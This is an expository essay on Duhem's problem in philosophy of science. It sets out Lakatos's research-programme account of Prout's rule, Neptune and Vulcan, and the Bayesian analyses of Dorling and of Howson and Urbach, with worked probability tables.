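Lakatos (1968) applied this approach to Prout's rule in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Joseph Agassi, a colleague of Popper's, had suggested that chemists could keep a hypothesis in the hope that the facts would adjust themselves to it, and Lakatos asked how facts could do that.

He began by stating the conflict more carefully. An atomic weight of 35.5 contradicts Prout's theory only if the chemist has weighed a pure element. So the core theory must be that every pure element's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and Stas's result that chlorine is a pure element and weighs 35.5.

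Lakatos imagined that the chemist has put the gas through seventeen purifying procedures. If he is careful, he can be sure that he carried out all seventeen. But to conclude that the gas is pure, he also has to assume that these procedures remove everything except a single element. This assumption is a theory about purification, and it may be false. Lakatos called it the interpretative theory, because the chemist uses it to turn what he did and saw into a reported fact. Prout's rule is the explanatory theory, because it is meant to explain that fact.

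The chemist could instead start from Prout's rule, observe that the gas does not have a whole-number weight, and conclude that seventeen procedures were not enough to purify it. The impurity would then be a "fact" that counts against the theory of purification. Stas's reading on the balance is the same in both cases. The experiment shows only that Prout's rule and the theory of purification cannot both be true.

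To choose between the two theories, Lakatos proposed that scientists try replacing first one, then the other, and then perhaps both. They should keep the combination that most increases corroborated content, meaning new predictions that observation has confirmed.

In 1694 Newton told John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, that some of his data needed reinterpreting because they conflicted with Newton's theory of the Moon. According to Lakatos, Newton also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. Astronomers can check the refraction theory on objects other than the Moon, because it applies to everything in the sky. Newton's correction therefore differs from Thomson's supposition that a gas had been a few degrees warmer than the record showed, which explained only one awkward number.

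Prout and his successors tried several changes to the assumptions behind the chlorine figure, and changed the rule itself. We can use Lakatos's definitions to score each change, though he did not do so himself.

| Change | What it newly predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silver chloride loses chlorine as it dries (Prout) | Acid fumes and a loss of weight on further heating | Turner found no acid and almost no loss |
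| The unit is half of hydrogen's weight (Marignac, 1840s) | Nothing, since it permits more values than before | It fits 35.5 because Marignac chose it to |
| The unit is a quarter (Dumas, 1857) | Nothing, since it permits more values still | The same problem, with more values allowed |
| Compounds hold a slight excess of one element (Marignac, 1860) | Small departures from exact proportions | Marignac had no evidence of them |
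| Pure chlorine has atoms of more than one weight | Physical methods should be able to separate them | Aston found atoms of 35 and 37 |

A chemist who followed Lakatos in 1830 would have encouraged Prout to look for faults in the analysis of silver chloride, because Turner could test that idea and did. By 1860 the same chemist would have had to admit that none of the rescues had produced a successful new prediction. But Stas, who abandoned whole numbers, offered no replacement and so made no new predictions either. By Lakatos's standard, neither side was ahead in 1860. After Aston's experiments, the best choice was clearly to keep whole numbers as an approximation and replace the theory of purification.

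### Was Prout's programme making progress?

In his 1970 essay, reprinted in the 1978 book, Lakatos described Prout's programme as "progressing in an ocean of anomalies". Its hard core was the whole-number rule, and its positive heuristic was to overthrow the theories that chemists relied on when they purified and weighed elements. He wrote that Prout's followers had defeated these theories one after another, that Stas gave up out of frustration, and that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme.

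Lakatos is too kind to the Proutians. He names none of the purification theories they supposedly defeated, and better purification did not bring chlorine's atomic weight any closer to a whole number. Their two cuts to the unit were degenerating by his own definition. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages, and he backed this with a theory of how chemists might separate the components. Lakatos counts this as a proper scientific proposal, but it led to no new facts.

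The idea that finally worked came from the study of radioactivity, which Lakatos calls a distant research programme. Lakatos remarks that the Proutians never dreamt of building centrifuges to separate elements. Yet in 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had argued that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, they could be separated by density. Maxwell took the failure to separate them as proof that they were all alike.

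Lakatos's main text describes Prout as fully aware of the anomalies, but in a footnote Lakatos admits that the real Prout denied there were any and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36. He called his version a "rational reconstruction", meaning history rewritten to bring out the reasons for what happened. Prout's programme is therefore weak evidence that Lakatos's standard works, because Lakatos improved the record before he judged it. He was still right on the more modest point that somebody had good reason to keep working on Prout's idea in 1860, since no other theory explained why so many atomic weights were nearly whole numbers.

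### Neptune and Vulcan

Lakatos used to tell his students a story about a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it and calculates where to look. When nobody finds one, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may blame its instruments. He never doubts Newton's theory. Lakatos thought this could still be excellent science, as long as every step predicts something new and some of the predictions eventually come true.

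The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed unseen matter to explain an orbit that did not fit Newton's theory. He first calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to account for the irregularities of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving round faster than Newton's theory could explain. He proposed that the cause was either a planet (Vulcan) or a group of smaller bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades without success.

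Before the searches, Lakatos's standard did not favour one of these rescues over the other. Both were theoretically progressive, because they kept Newton's laws and predicted matter in a part of the solar system where no rival theory predicted any. That was a reason to search both places, but it did not indicate which search would succeed. Astronomers could have removed the Mercury anomaly more easily by declaring Mercury an exception to the law of gravitation, but Lakatos would have called that degenerating because it predicted nothing.

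The discovery of Neptune made the first rescue empirically progressive, and Lakatos notes that it strengthened Newton's programme whether Le Verrier or his English rival John Couch Adams deserved the credit. Searches did not confirm the only new fact the Vulcan hypothesis predicted. Under the negative heuristic, that failure counted against the protective belt and not against Newton's laws. Newtonians could still try another explanation, and the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed a cloud of dust near the Sun.

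Mercury remained an unsolved problem in a successful programme until Einstein explained its orbit in 1915. Lakatos argued that only Einstein's explanation turned a dull anomaly into a refutation. In his view, an anomaly can end in three ways. Scientists may solve it within the programme, as they did with Uranus, and it becomes a success. They may solve it within a rival programme, as Einstein did with Mercury, and it becomes a counterexample. Or a separate programme may explain it, and it stops being an anomaly. This last description fits chlorine better than Lakatos's own account, which treats the case as a victory for the Proutians.

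Nobody could have used Duhem's good sense to tell the two rescues apart in advance either. Lakatos's advantage is that he can state exactly what changed afterwards, but only because somebody had looked for what the rescues predicted.

### What makes a prediction new

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit was a problem for Lakatos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if no rival theory predicted it and nobody already knew it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for more than half a century, so by this definition Einstein earned no credit for explaining it, although physicists generally thought he deserved a good deal.

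Lakatos already had one answer to the problem. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived from his theory of the atom a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen that Johann Balmer had published long before. Lakatos argued that Bohr had nevertheless predicted a new fact, because Balmer's formula described the lines while Bohr's described energy levels inside the atom. This is too generous, because almost any new theory redescribes the facts it explains, so almost any theory would count as predicting new facts. For example, a Proutian could have redescribed chlorine's atomic weight of 35.5 as seventy-one half-units and claimed that as a discovery.

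Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos in London, suggested a better definition in 1973. He counted a fact as novel if explaining it was not part of the problem the theory was designed to solve. John Worrall, another member of the group, later emphasized whether the scientist had used the fact in building the theory, for example to choose the value of an adjustable number. The two versions can disagree about Mercury. Einstein had hoped for years to explain its orbit and had tested an earlier theory against it, so the orbit may not count as novel on Zahar's version. But general relativity contains no number that he could have adjusted to get Mercury right. The extra motion, about 43 arcseconds a century, follows from the equations once one puts in the Sun's mass and the size and shape of the orbit, so Einstein deserves full credit on Worrall's version.

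Lakatos accepted Zahar's amendment in his last paper, which they wrote together about Copernicus. It helps with an old objection that Lakatos had never properly answered. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes could not see why a theory should gain more support from a fact just because someone predicted it first, when the evidence is the same either way. This is much easier to answer if "novel" means that the scientist did not use the fact to build the theory, rather than that the fact was new in time. Marignac chose half-units because chlorine weighs 35.5, so his version was bound to fit chlorine whether or not atoms are made of half-units, and the agreement did not test it. The weights of other elements could still have counted for or against his version, because he had not chosen the unit to fit them.

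The later definition is better but harder to apply, because it may take a historian to find out what went into a theory, while anyone can look up when a fact became known. A prediction of something still unknown avoids this difficulty, because nobody can build a theory out of a fact they do not have. That may be why scientists find such predictions so convincing.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought these standards ruled nothing out. Lakatos allowed supporters of a programme that seems to be degenerating to wait, because it may be about to recover. Feyerabend argued that without a time limit they could wait for ever, and calling a programme "progressive" or "degenerating" would not restrict what scientists could do. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a similar complaint, since he wanted criteria that a scientist could apply at the time.

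Lakatos refused to limit how long a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it. He replied that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. On his view, scientists who stay must not deny the programme's poor record, and the records of both programmes must be public at all times.

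Lakatos had good reason not to set a deadline. Around 1930, some radioactive decays seemed to violate the conservation of energy, and Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, the neutrino, was carrying away the missing energy. Like Neptune and Vulcan, the neutrino was an unseen object proposed to explain an anomaly. Lakatos could find no serious sign of progress in the leading neutrino theory by 1936, and he thought its status very doubtful even between 1936 and 1950. Physicists detected the particle in 1956. A twenty-year limit would have ended the search too early, though Vulcan's supporters had longer than that and found nothing.

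But Lakatos did not keep judgment separate from advice. In the same reply he wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse them money. An editor who follows this advice has to decide when a programme has degenerated far enough, which is the question Feyerabend had asked. Lakatos conceded that such decisions would take common sense and might be controversial. That brings back some of the personal judgment he had criticised in Duhem, although he gives the editor something more definite to look at.

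A case from Lakatos's own circle shows the risk in his advice to stop funding degenerating programmes. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups of people differ in their average IQ scores. One explained the differences by heredity and the other by environment, and Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Flynn then showed in 1987 that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not explain why people scored so differently from their own children or grandchildren, so the environmental programme moved into the lead. Lakatos had always allowed for such comebacks, but a foundation that followed his advice in 1974 would have stopped funding the programme that was about to do better.

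His reply therefore gives scientists a usable criterion for judging a rescue, but not for deciding when to give up a theory. Each time they change the theory, they can record what the change newly predicts, whether they used the relevant data to devise it, and later how the prediction turned out. Such a record would have exposed the weakness of Dumas's quarter-units in 1857. Scientists can also use it to answer a colleague who insists that a theory is doing well. They cannot tell from it how many failures are too many, or which of their current assumptions is false.

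### When there is no better theory

Lakatos held that scientists could reject a programme altogether only if it had a rival. The rival has to explain everything the old programme explained and predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true. Without a better theory, he thought, a failed prediction showed only that nobody had yet been clever enough to rescue the old one. On this view, astronomers in 1880 were right to keep Newton's theory despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and chemists in 1860 did not have sufficient reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

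The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Lakatos meant this to commit people to believing a bad theory until a better one arrives, even if it seems to. He wrote as though it was reasonable to give up Marxism because its bold predictions had failed and its supporters had explained every failure afterwards. He did not first ask for a better theory of where capitalism was heading. He also explained in a footnote that rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it. A scientist can keep working on an idea without believing it. A chemist in 1860 could have looked for a way to save whole-number atomic weights and still used 35.46 for chlorine in his calculations.

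The lack of a rival protected Newton's and Prout's programmes equally, but they did not deserve equal confidence. When the search for Vulcan failed, Newton's programme already had Neptune and many other successes behind it, whereas Prout's defenders had twice reduced his unit to fit the data. Lakatos could describe this difference but had no way to turn it into a degree of belief. He did not want one, because he agreed with Popper that every scientific theory has a probability of zero. He also admitted that he needed a further principle to connect a programme's progress with its truth. Jon Dorling rejected the zero-probability claim and argued that Bayes's theorem explains why Lakatos's rule works.

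## Dorling: how Bayes's theorem divides the blame

Scientists often celebrate a successful prediction and shrug off a similar failure. Lakatos thought this could be reasonable as long as the theory kept predicting new facts. Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to work out when it is reasonable and how far a failure should lower a scientist's confidence. He published a first answer in 1979, applying Bayes's theorem to one case from astronomy. In that paper, "rational" means only that scientists change their degrees of belief as the theorem requires (quoted in Mayo's *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, 1997). In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he went back over the calculation and found that it depended on less than he had thought.

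Dorling answered the objection that every theory has a probability of zero by arguing that nobody who accepted Newton's theory was betting that it held at every distance and for all time. What matters is the probability that the theory is right about the question at hand, which here was the motion of the Moon and planets. Whether a scientist puts that probability at 0.6 or 0.9 depends partly on how wide a range of cases the theory has to cover.

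### The Moon's acceleration

Records of ancient eclipses suggest that the Moon now goes round the Earth slightly faster than it used to. Edmond Halley suspected this in 1695, and in 1749 Richard Dunthorne estimated that the Moon gains about 10 arcseconds in a century. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace found a cause in Newton's theory. The Sun's pull slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, but this effect shrinks as the Earth's orbit becomes more circular, so the Moon moves closer to the Earth and goes round faster. Laplace's calculation accounted for the whole acceleration. Astronomers regarded it as "a great scientific triumph", according to *Adams*, a chapter of *Great Astronomers*, and nobody questioned it for about fifty years.

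John Couch Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's explanation, which he called "essentially incomplete". Laplace had assumed that the area swept out in a given time by the line from the Earth to the Moon never permanently changes. The Sun also pulls the Moon forwards and backwards along its orbit, and astronomers had supposed that these pulls cancel out. Adams's *On the secular variation of the moon's mean motion* (1853) showed that they don't quite cancel while the Earth's orbit is changing shape. Once astronomers had corrected Laplace's explanation, Newton's theory explained only about half of the observed acceleration.

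Astronomers argued for several years about whether Adams was right, but those who accepted his result did not give up Newton's theory. In the 1860s Charles-Eugène Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that tidal friction was slowing the Earth's rotation. Because astronomers used that rotation as their clock, a lengthening day would make the Moon appear to speed up even if its real motion had not changed. Atomic clocks have since confirmed that the day is getting longer.

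T is the part of Newton's theory that Laplace and Adams used. A is the assumption that nothing affecting the Earth's rotation, such as tidal friction or permanent winds, contributes more than about a tenth of the Moon's apparent acceleration. E is the acceleration that astronomers observed. Because of Laplace's mistake, they saw the same E first as a success for T and A together and later as a failure. Dorling therefore called the episode "an almost perfect controlled experiment". This slightly overstates the case, since the dispute over Adams's mathematics blurred the change from success to failure. The abstract of the 1979 paper, reproduced on PhilArchive, uses the more cautious term "quasi-historical" for the example.

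### The calculation

Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6 before comparing the prediction with the observations. He also assumed that T and A were independent, meaning that learning whether one was true would not change the astronomer's belief in the other. The probability of each combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. For example, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

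The next step is to ask how probable E is under each combination:

- If T and A are both true, E cannot happen, because they jointly predict a smaller acceleration.
- If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and nobody can predict its size. Dorling gave E a probability of 1/20, roughly the chance that such an influence would have the right sign and come within 10 per cent of the right amount. He used the same figure whether T was true or false, because the unknown influence would hide any difference between Newton's theory and its rivals.
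- If T is false and A is true, one of T's rivals has to produce E without help from the tides. Most serious rivals could not, since in any theory where the forces depend only on distance, the Moon should not keep speeding up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel did predict an acceleration, but Laplace had shown that it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

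Dorling estimated that only one fiftieth of the astronomer's belief in T's rivals went to rivals that would produce an effect of the right kind, and he thought this was generous. This fraction, the rival share r, is a share of belief, so it includes theories that nobody has thought of yet, and we cannot find it by counting theories. Even the rivals that would produce the right kind of effect have only a 1/20 chance of getting its size right.

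| Combination | Probability before E | Probability of E | Product | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/50 × 1/20 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.02006. The probability of T has fallen from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of A from 0.6 to 0.003.

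The same steps give a general formula. Write k for the 1/20. If T is true, E can happen only when A is false, so its probability is k × p(not-A). If T is false, its probability is r × k × p(A) + k × p(not-A). Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds on T by the first of these divided by the second, and k cancels:

new o(T) = o(T) × p(not-A) / (r × p(A) + p(not-A)) = o(T) / (1 + r × o(A))

For A, the probability of E is r × k × p(not-T) if A is true and k if A is false. Therefore

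new o(A) = r × p(not-T) × o(A)

With Dorling's figures, the odds on T fall from 9 to 9 / (1 + 0.03) = 8.74, while the odds on A fall from 1.5 to 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.003. *Methodology*, a chapter by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives a more general version in which E may be more probable under T than under its rivals even when A is false.

An astronomer who followed this calculation could have concluded that something was disturbing the Earth's rotation before anyone had evidence about the tides. Lakatos would have first asked what else tidal friction predicted. Dorling's astronomer needs no new prediction, because she has already judged that almost nothing else could explain E. Her conclusion about the Earth is a strong one to base on the Moon's position and an opinion about rival theories of gravity. But it doesn't identify the tides as the cause, since A would be false if any of several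 influences were large enough.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Before Adams found the mistake, astronomers thought T and A together predicted E. We can represent their view by changing the first entry in the "Probability of E" column from 0 to 1 and leaving the others alone. The probability of T then rises from 0.9 to 0.996 and that of A from 0.6 to 0.964. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter, reports the same figures from Dorling's 1979 paper.

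Success raises the odds on T from 9 to about 271, a factor of 30, while failure lowers them from 9 to 8.74, a factor of 1.03. When T and A correctly predict E, they give it a probability of 1, and no other combination gives it more than 1/20. When they fail, the result can be reconciled with T only by assuming an unknown influence, but nearly all T's rivals require one too, so the failure gives the astronomer little reason to prefer a rival.

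In 1979 Dorling concluded that a theory could survive a long series of such failures if it had an occasional success. On his figures, it would take more than a hundred failures to cancel one success. But this assumes that r stays at 1/50 each time, and it won't if the same rivals explain one anomaly after another. Suppose one small group of rivals, which starts with a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability, explains every anomaly, while T's defenders have to blame a new auxiliary assumption each time, always one with a probability of 0.6. T starts out 450 times as probable as the group. Each anomaly multiplies the group's odds against T by 1/0.4 = 2.5, so after seven anomalies the group is more probable than T. T's defenders therefore need to check whether the anomalies have a common explanation as well as how damaging each one is.

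### What decides where the blame falls

A can take nearly all the blame even when it starts out more probable than T. Dorling had thought it mattered a good deal that A was initially less probable, but in 1982 he tried reversing the two figures. With T at 0.6 and A at 0.9, the probability of T falls only to 0.56, while that of A falls to 0.07.

How the blame is divided depends on the rival share, r. In this table, only r changes, and the starting probabilities stay at 0.6 for T and 0.9 for A.

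| Rival share, r | T after E | A after E |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 1/10 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 1/2 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

After the anomaly, T is more probable than A whenever o(T) is greater than r × o(A). With these starting figures, T and A are equally probable when r is one sixth.

A small rival share protects T less when A is very well established. If T starts at 0.9 and A at 0.99, with r still 1/50, T falls to 0.75 and A to about 0.17. Dorling remarked that a fall from 0.9 to 0.75 doesn't look too bad, but he warned that large changes can look small when probabilities are near 1. Here the odds on T fall by two-thirds. If A starts at 0.999, T ends at about 0.30 and A at about 0.67, so most of the blame moves to T.

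Dorling had stated stricter conditions in 1979. As *The Duhem Problem* quotes him, scientists may dismiss a refutation only if T starts with a probability "substantially greater than 1/2" and no plausible rival can readily explain the anomaly. He wrote that his paper was meant to attack the "cavalier attitude" that Lakatos, Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's followers took to refutations. Hartmann (2024), himself a Bayesian, doubts that the solution would have impressed Lakatos.

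The 1982 paper keeps the condition about rivals but makes the one about T's starting probability less important. If r × o(A) is small, the anomaly hardly changes the odds on T, whatever they were before. A scientist who gave T a probability of only 0.3 would still give it about 0.3 afterwards, so she would have no new reason to abandon it. The 1982 paper also corrects Dorling's impression that the result depended on the precise predictions of the hard sciences. The 1/20 cancels out of both formulas, so the same division of blame can occur when a theory predicts only that something will go up or down. Precision still matters when a prediction succeeds, because a success that was unlikely to happen by chance is stronger evidence for the theory.

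### When a rival predicts the anomaly

If T has one main rival and that rival predicts E, r is close to 1. The formulas then reduce to

new o(T) = p(not-A) × o(T)

new o(A) = p(not-T) × o(A)

and whichever of T and A was more probable at the start loses less. Dorling thought this was the usual situation in the social sciences, where it is generally easy to find a plausible rival that would have predicted the embarrassing result. His main example was Karl Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, as most other theories would have led people to expect. Marx also had to be almost certain of his auxiliary assumptions, for instance that workers would not gain power within the capitalist system, because otherwise he could not have predicted a revolution. With r near 1 and p(not-A) near 0, the failure does severe damage to T.

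Physicists create the same situation when they design an experiment to decide between two theories. Dorling's example was a test of quantum theory, which predicts that measurements on certain pairs of particles will be strongly correlated. Local hidden-variable theories, in which each particle carries its own instructions and nothing done to one immediately affects the other, predict weaker correlations. As Dorling tells it, Richard Holt did the experiment first and did not find the correlations that quantum theory predicted. John Clauser could find nothing wrong with Holt's apparatus and got the same result with it. He then found the correlations with an apparatus of his own. Clauser published this result, Holt did not publish his, and physicists took Clauser's as excellent evidence for quantum theory.

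Dorling chose figures to make this as puzzling as possible. He supposed that both men slightly favoured hidden variables, so that quantum theory, T, had a prior probability of 45 per cent. He also supposed that they trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's, giving Holt's an 80 per cent chance of being sensitive enough and Clauser's 50 per cent.

1. Holt finds no strong correlations. Hidden-variable theories predict this, and an insensitive apparatus would give the same result whichever theory was true. The odds on quantum theory are therefore multiplied by 0.2, the chance that Holt's apparatus would miss the correlations if they were there. Its probability falls from 45 to 14 per cent.
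2. The same result lowers confidence in Holt's apparatus. The odds on it fall from 4 to 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, which is a probability of 69 per cent. Dorling suggested that Holt did not publish because there was now a chance of more than 30 per cent that his apparatus was not sensitive enough.
3. Clauser finds the correlations, with a 1 per cent chance that they are a random fluctuation. If quantum theory is true, the probability of this result is 1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.505, and if it is false the probability is 0.01. The odds on quantum theory rise by a factor of 50.5, which takes its probability from 14 to 89 per cent.
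4. Confidence in Clauser's apparatus rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

So a tentative result from the less trusted apparatus outweighed a firmer result both men had hoped for. An insensitive apparatus can easily miss a correlation but will rarely produce the one quantum theory predicts. The starting figures are Dorling's guesses about what the two men believed, but the conclusion does not depend closely on them. Even if quantum theory had started with a probability of 20 per cent, it would have ended at 72 per cent.

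### Failures that help a theory and successes that harm it

So far, E has been equally probable under T and under its rivals once A is false. Sometimes E is much easier to explain if T is true, even though T and A predicted something else. Dorling illustrated this with an experiment named after Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas. It tested the theory that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If so, magnetising a suspended iron rod should make it twist by an amount that physicists can calculate. In Dorling's account the experiment gave the expected result except that it was wrong by a factor of two. (Einstein and de Haas themselves reported agreement in 1915, and later experimenters found the discrepancy.)

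The calculation was so simple that nobody could find a mistake in it, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the result. Physicists attributed the discrepancy to some mysterious cause and still took the result as strong support for the theory, T. To see why, let A be the assumption that there is no mysterious cause, and let q be the probability that the rod would twist by the observed amount if T were false. Dorling took this amount to be quite likely if T was true and a mysterious cause was at work, so the result multiplies the odds on T by roughly p(not-A) / q.

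Dorling said that the odds on A were at least 1,000 to 1 and that q was considerably less than one in a thousand. These limits alone do not show that the theory gained support. If an unknown cause has a probability of one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred thousand, the odds on the theory rise a hundredfold. If both are one in a hundred thousand, the odds do not change. Physicists also have to judge that an unknown cause, however unlikely, is still much more likely than a coincidence. That seems reasonable here, because without circulating currents there was no obvious reason for the rod to twist by anything close to the predicted amount. The theory was only partly right, since quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two, and physicists now attribute most of iron's magnetism to the spin of its electrons rather than their motion around the nucleus.

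The physicists raised their confidence in the theory because they learned how close the result was to the prediction. If they had learned only that the prediction was wrong, they would have had to lower their confidence, and most other wrong results would also have counted against the theory. The example therefore does not show that physicists can design an experiment that will support their theory whatever happens.

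The opposite can happen too. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke supported a rival to general relativity which predicted that Mercury's extra motion would be about 5 arcseconds a century smaller. The astronomers' figure agreed with general relativity, but Dicke argued that this was weak evidence for his own theory. Astronomers had calculated the figure from many other measurements, and had repeatedly revised such figures by several arcseconds. Dicke also knew of neglected effects that made a revision towards his prediction more likely. Dorling thought this was good reasoning, even though laser measurements of the distance to the Moon later led physicists to abandon Dicke's theory. The argument works only if the published figure is more likely to be wrong than right. It also depends on how good Dicke's reasons were for expecting a revision towards his prediction, since anybody can say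 that inconvenient data will change.

### Where the argument needs independence

All these calculations assume that T and A are independent. Dorling thought that scientists could usually make them independent by wording A carefully. One of his harder cases was Sigmund Freud's conclusion, from a patient's dream about white wolves, that the patient had seen his parents having sex. In Dorling's version of the story, the parents denied it, and Freud could reply that they had repressed the memory. But repression is part of Freud's theory, so anyone who believes the theory will also find repression more likely. To make A independent, Freud would have to specify, without using his theory, the circumstances in which parents would be unable to remember the event. Dorling thought the denial would damage the theory anyway, because one would expect honest parents to deny it if Freud was wrong.

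T and A do not stay independent after an anomaly. E rules out both being true, so any further evidence for one is now evidence against the other. Treating them as independent would give the wrong answer in the Holt and Clauser case. After Holt's result, the probability that his apparatus was sensitive enough was 69 per cent, and Clauser's result would leave it unchanged if it were still independent of quantum theory. But if quantum theory is true, Holt's apparatus must have missed the correlations. Dorling therefore went back to the original probabilities and updated on both results together. He gave the new probability as about 7 per cent, although his figures make it 8.6 per cent.

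### Why follow Bayes's theorem at all?

Dorling also argued that scientists who ignore Bayes's theorem can lose money whatever happens. He imagined that the astronomer Tycho Brahe gives his own theory, T, a probability of 2/3 and Copernicus's theory 1/3. A new telescope will show whether the mountains on the Moon stand upright. Copernicus's theory predicts that they do, while Tycho thinks the probability is only 1/4 if T is true. He therefore gives upright mountains a total probability of 1/4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 1/2. If the telescope shows them, Bayes's theorem requires him to lower the probability of T to 1/3. Suppose an opponent knows that he will keep it at 2/3.

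The opponent bets $100 at 5 to 1 that the mountains are upright and T is true, and $200 at even odds that they are not upright. Tycho considers both bets fair. If the mountains are not upright, the opponent loses $100 and wins $200. If they are upright, the opponent bets another $200 against T at the 2 to 1 odds Tycho still offers. He then wins $500 and loses $400 if T is true, or wins $400 and loses $300 if T is false. Tycho loses $100 in every case.

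This argument gives Tycho a reason to revise his beliefs as he said he would, at least if he is willing to bet on them. It does not show that he was right to start at 2/3, since his opponent could have set a similar trap if Tycho had started at 1/10. The lunar calculation has the same limitation. An astronomer who accepts 0.9, 0.6 and 1/50 has to blame A, but she can still ask why she should accept those numbers. Mayo calls the calculation a "homework problem" for this reason.

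## Howson and Urbach on Prout, and the dispute over where the probabilities come from

Prout and Thomson kept the whole-number rule and adjusted the measurements to fit. In *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued that this was rational, given what Prout and Thomson believed. They followed Dorling's method closely and used the case to show how Bayes's theorem solves Duhem's problem. One important difference from Dorling's case is that hardly any rival to Newton's theory could explain the Moon's acceleration, whereas a chemist who thought atomic weights could take any value could easily explain chlorine's.

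### The calculation

T is Prout's rule, and A is the assumption that the chemists' methods and materials were good enough to give an exact figure. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Howson and Urbach took the measured weight of chlorine to be 35.83, which is nearer to 36 than the 35.28 that Prout had printed. They judged that chemists like Prout and Thomson were fairly certain of T and less sure of A, but still thought A more likely true than false. Howson and Urbach represented these beliefs with probabilities of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A.

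Prout's paper gives some support to the lower figure for A. In the annotated text in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, he admits that his correction to the density of hydrogen chloride is "not rigidly accurate". His willingness to correct the measurement so loosely suggests that he did not have much faith in it.

Howson and Urbach's results follow if E has a probability of 0.02 when T is true and A is false, and 0.01 when T is false, whether or not A is true. The 0.01 is reasonable if chlorine's weight could lie anywhere between 35 and 36 and chemists report it to the nearest hundredth. The 0.02 is reasonable if poor measurements still tend to fall near the true value, because 35.83 is then a fairly likely reading for an element that weighs 36.

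| Combination | Probability before E | Probability of E | Product | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

Prout's rule falls from 0.9 to 0.878, and the accuracy of the measurements falls from 0.6 to 0.073. With these likelihoods the change in the odds on T is

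new o(T) = 2 × p(not-A) × o(T)

so the odds fall from 9 to 2 × 0.4 × 9 = 7.2. The formula has an odd consequence. A chemist who gave A exactly 0.5 would not change his mind about Prout at all, and one who thought the measurements were probably bad would become more confident in the rule after learning that chlorine weighs 35.83.

Howson and Urbach repeated the calculation with a starting probability of 0.7 for Prout's rule (T). The final probabilities were 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A. They pointed out that the rule was "still more likely to be true than false" and concluded that the result did not depend much on the exact figures.

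### Other starting points

Lowering T from 0.9 to 0.7 is a mild test because it leaves A at 0.6. The first two rows of this table come from Howson and Urbach. The other three use the same likelihoods for chemists they did not consider.

| Chemist | T before | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prout or Thomson | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| A less confident supporter | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
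| Someone wary of any new theory | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Someone who trusts the measurements more than the rule | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| A chemist of the 1860s | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The fourth chemist has the first one's probabilities for T and A swapped, and he blames Prout's rule. When Dorling swapped the same two figures in the lunar case, most of the blame still fell on A. His result was robust because only a fiftieth of the belief in Newton's rivals went to theories that could explain the anomaly with A true. In Prout's case that share is 1, because if Prout's rule is false, a weight of 35.83 is as probable with good measurements as with bad ones. The verdict therefore depends on how much the chemist trusts the measurements. After the anomaly, T is more probable than A only if twice the initial odds on T exceed the initial odds on A. A chemist who gave A 0.95 would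 have to start with more than 0.9 on Prout's rule to still consider it more probable than A.

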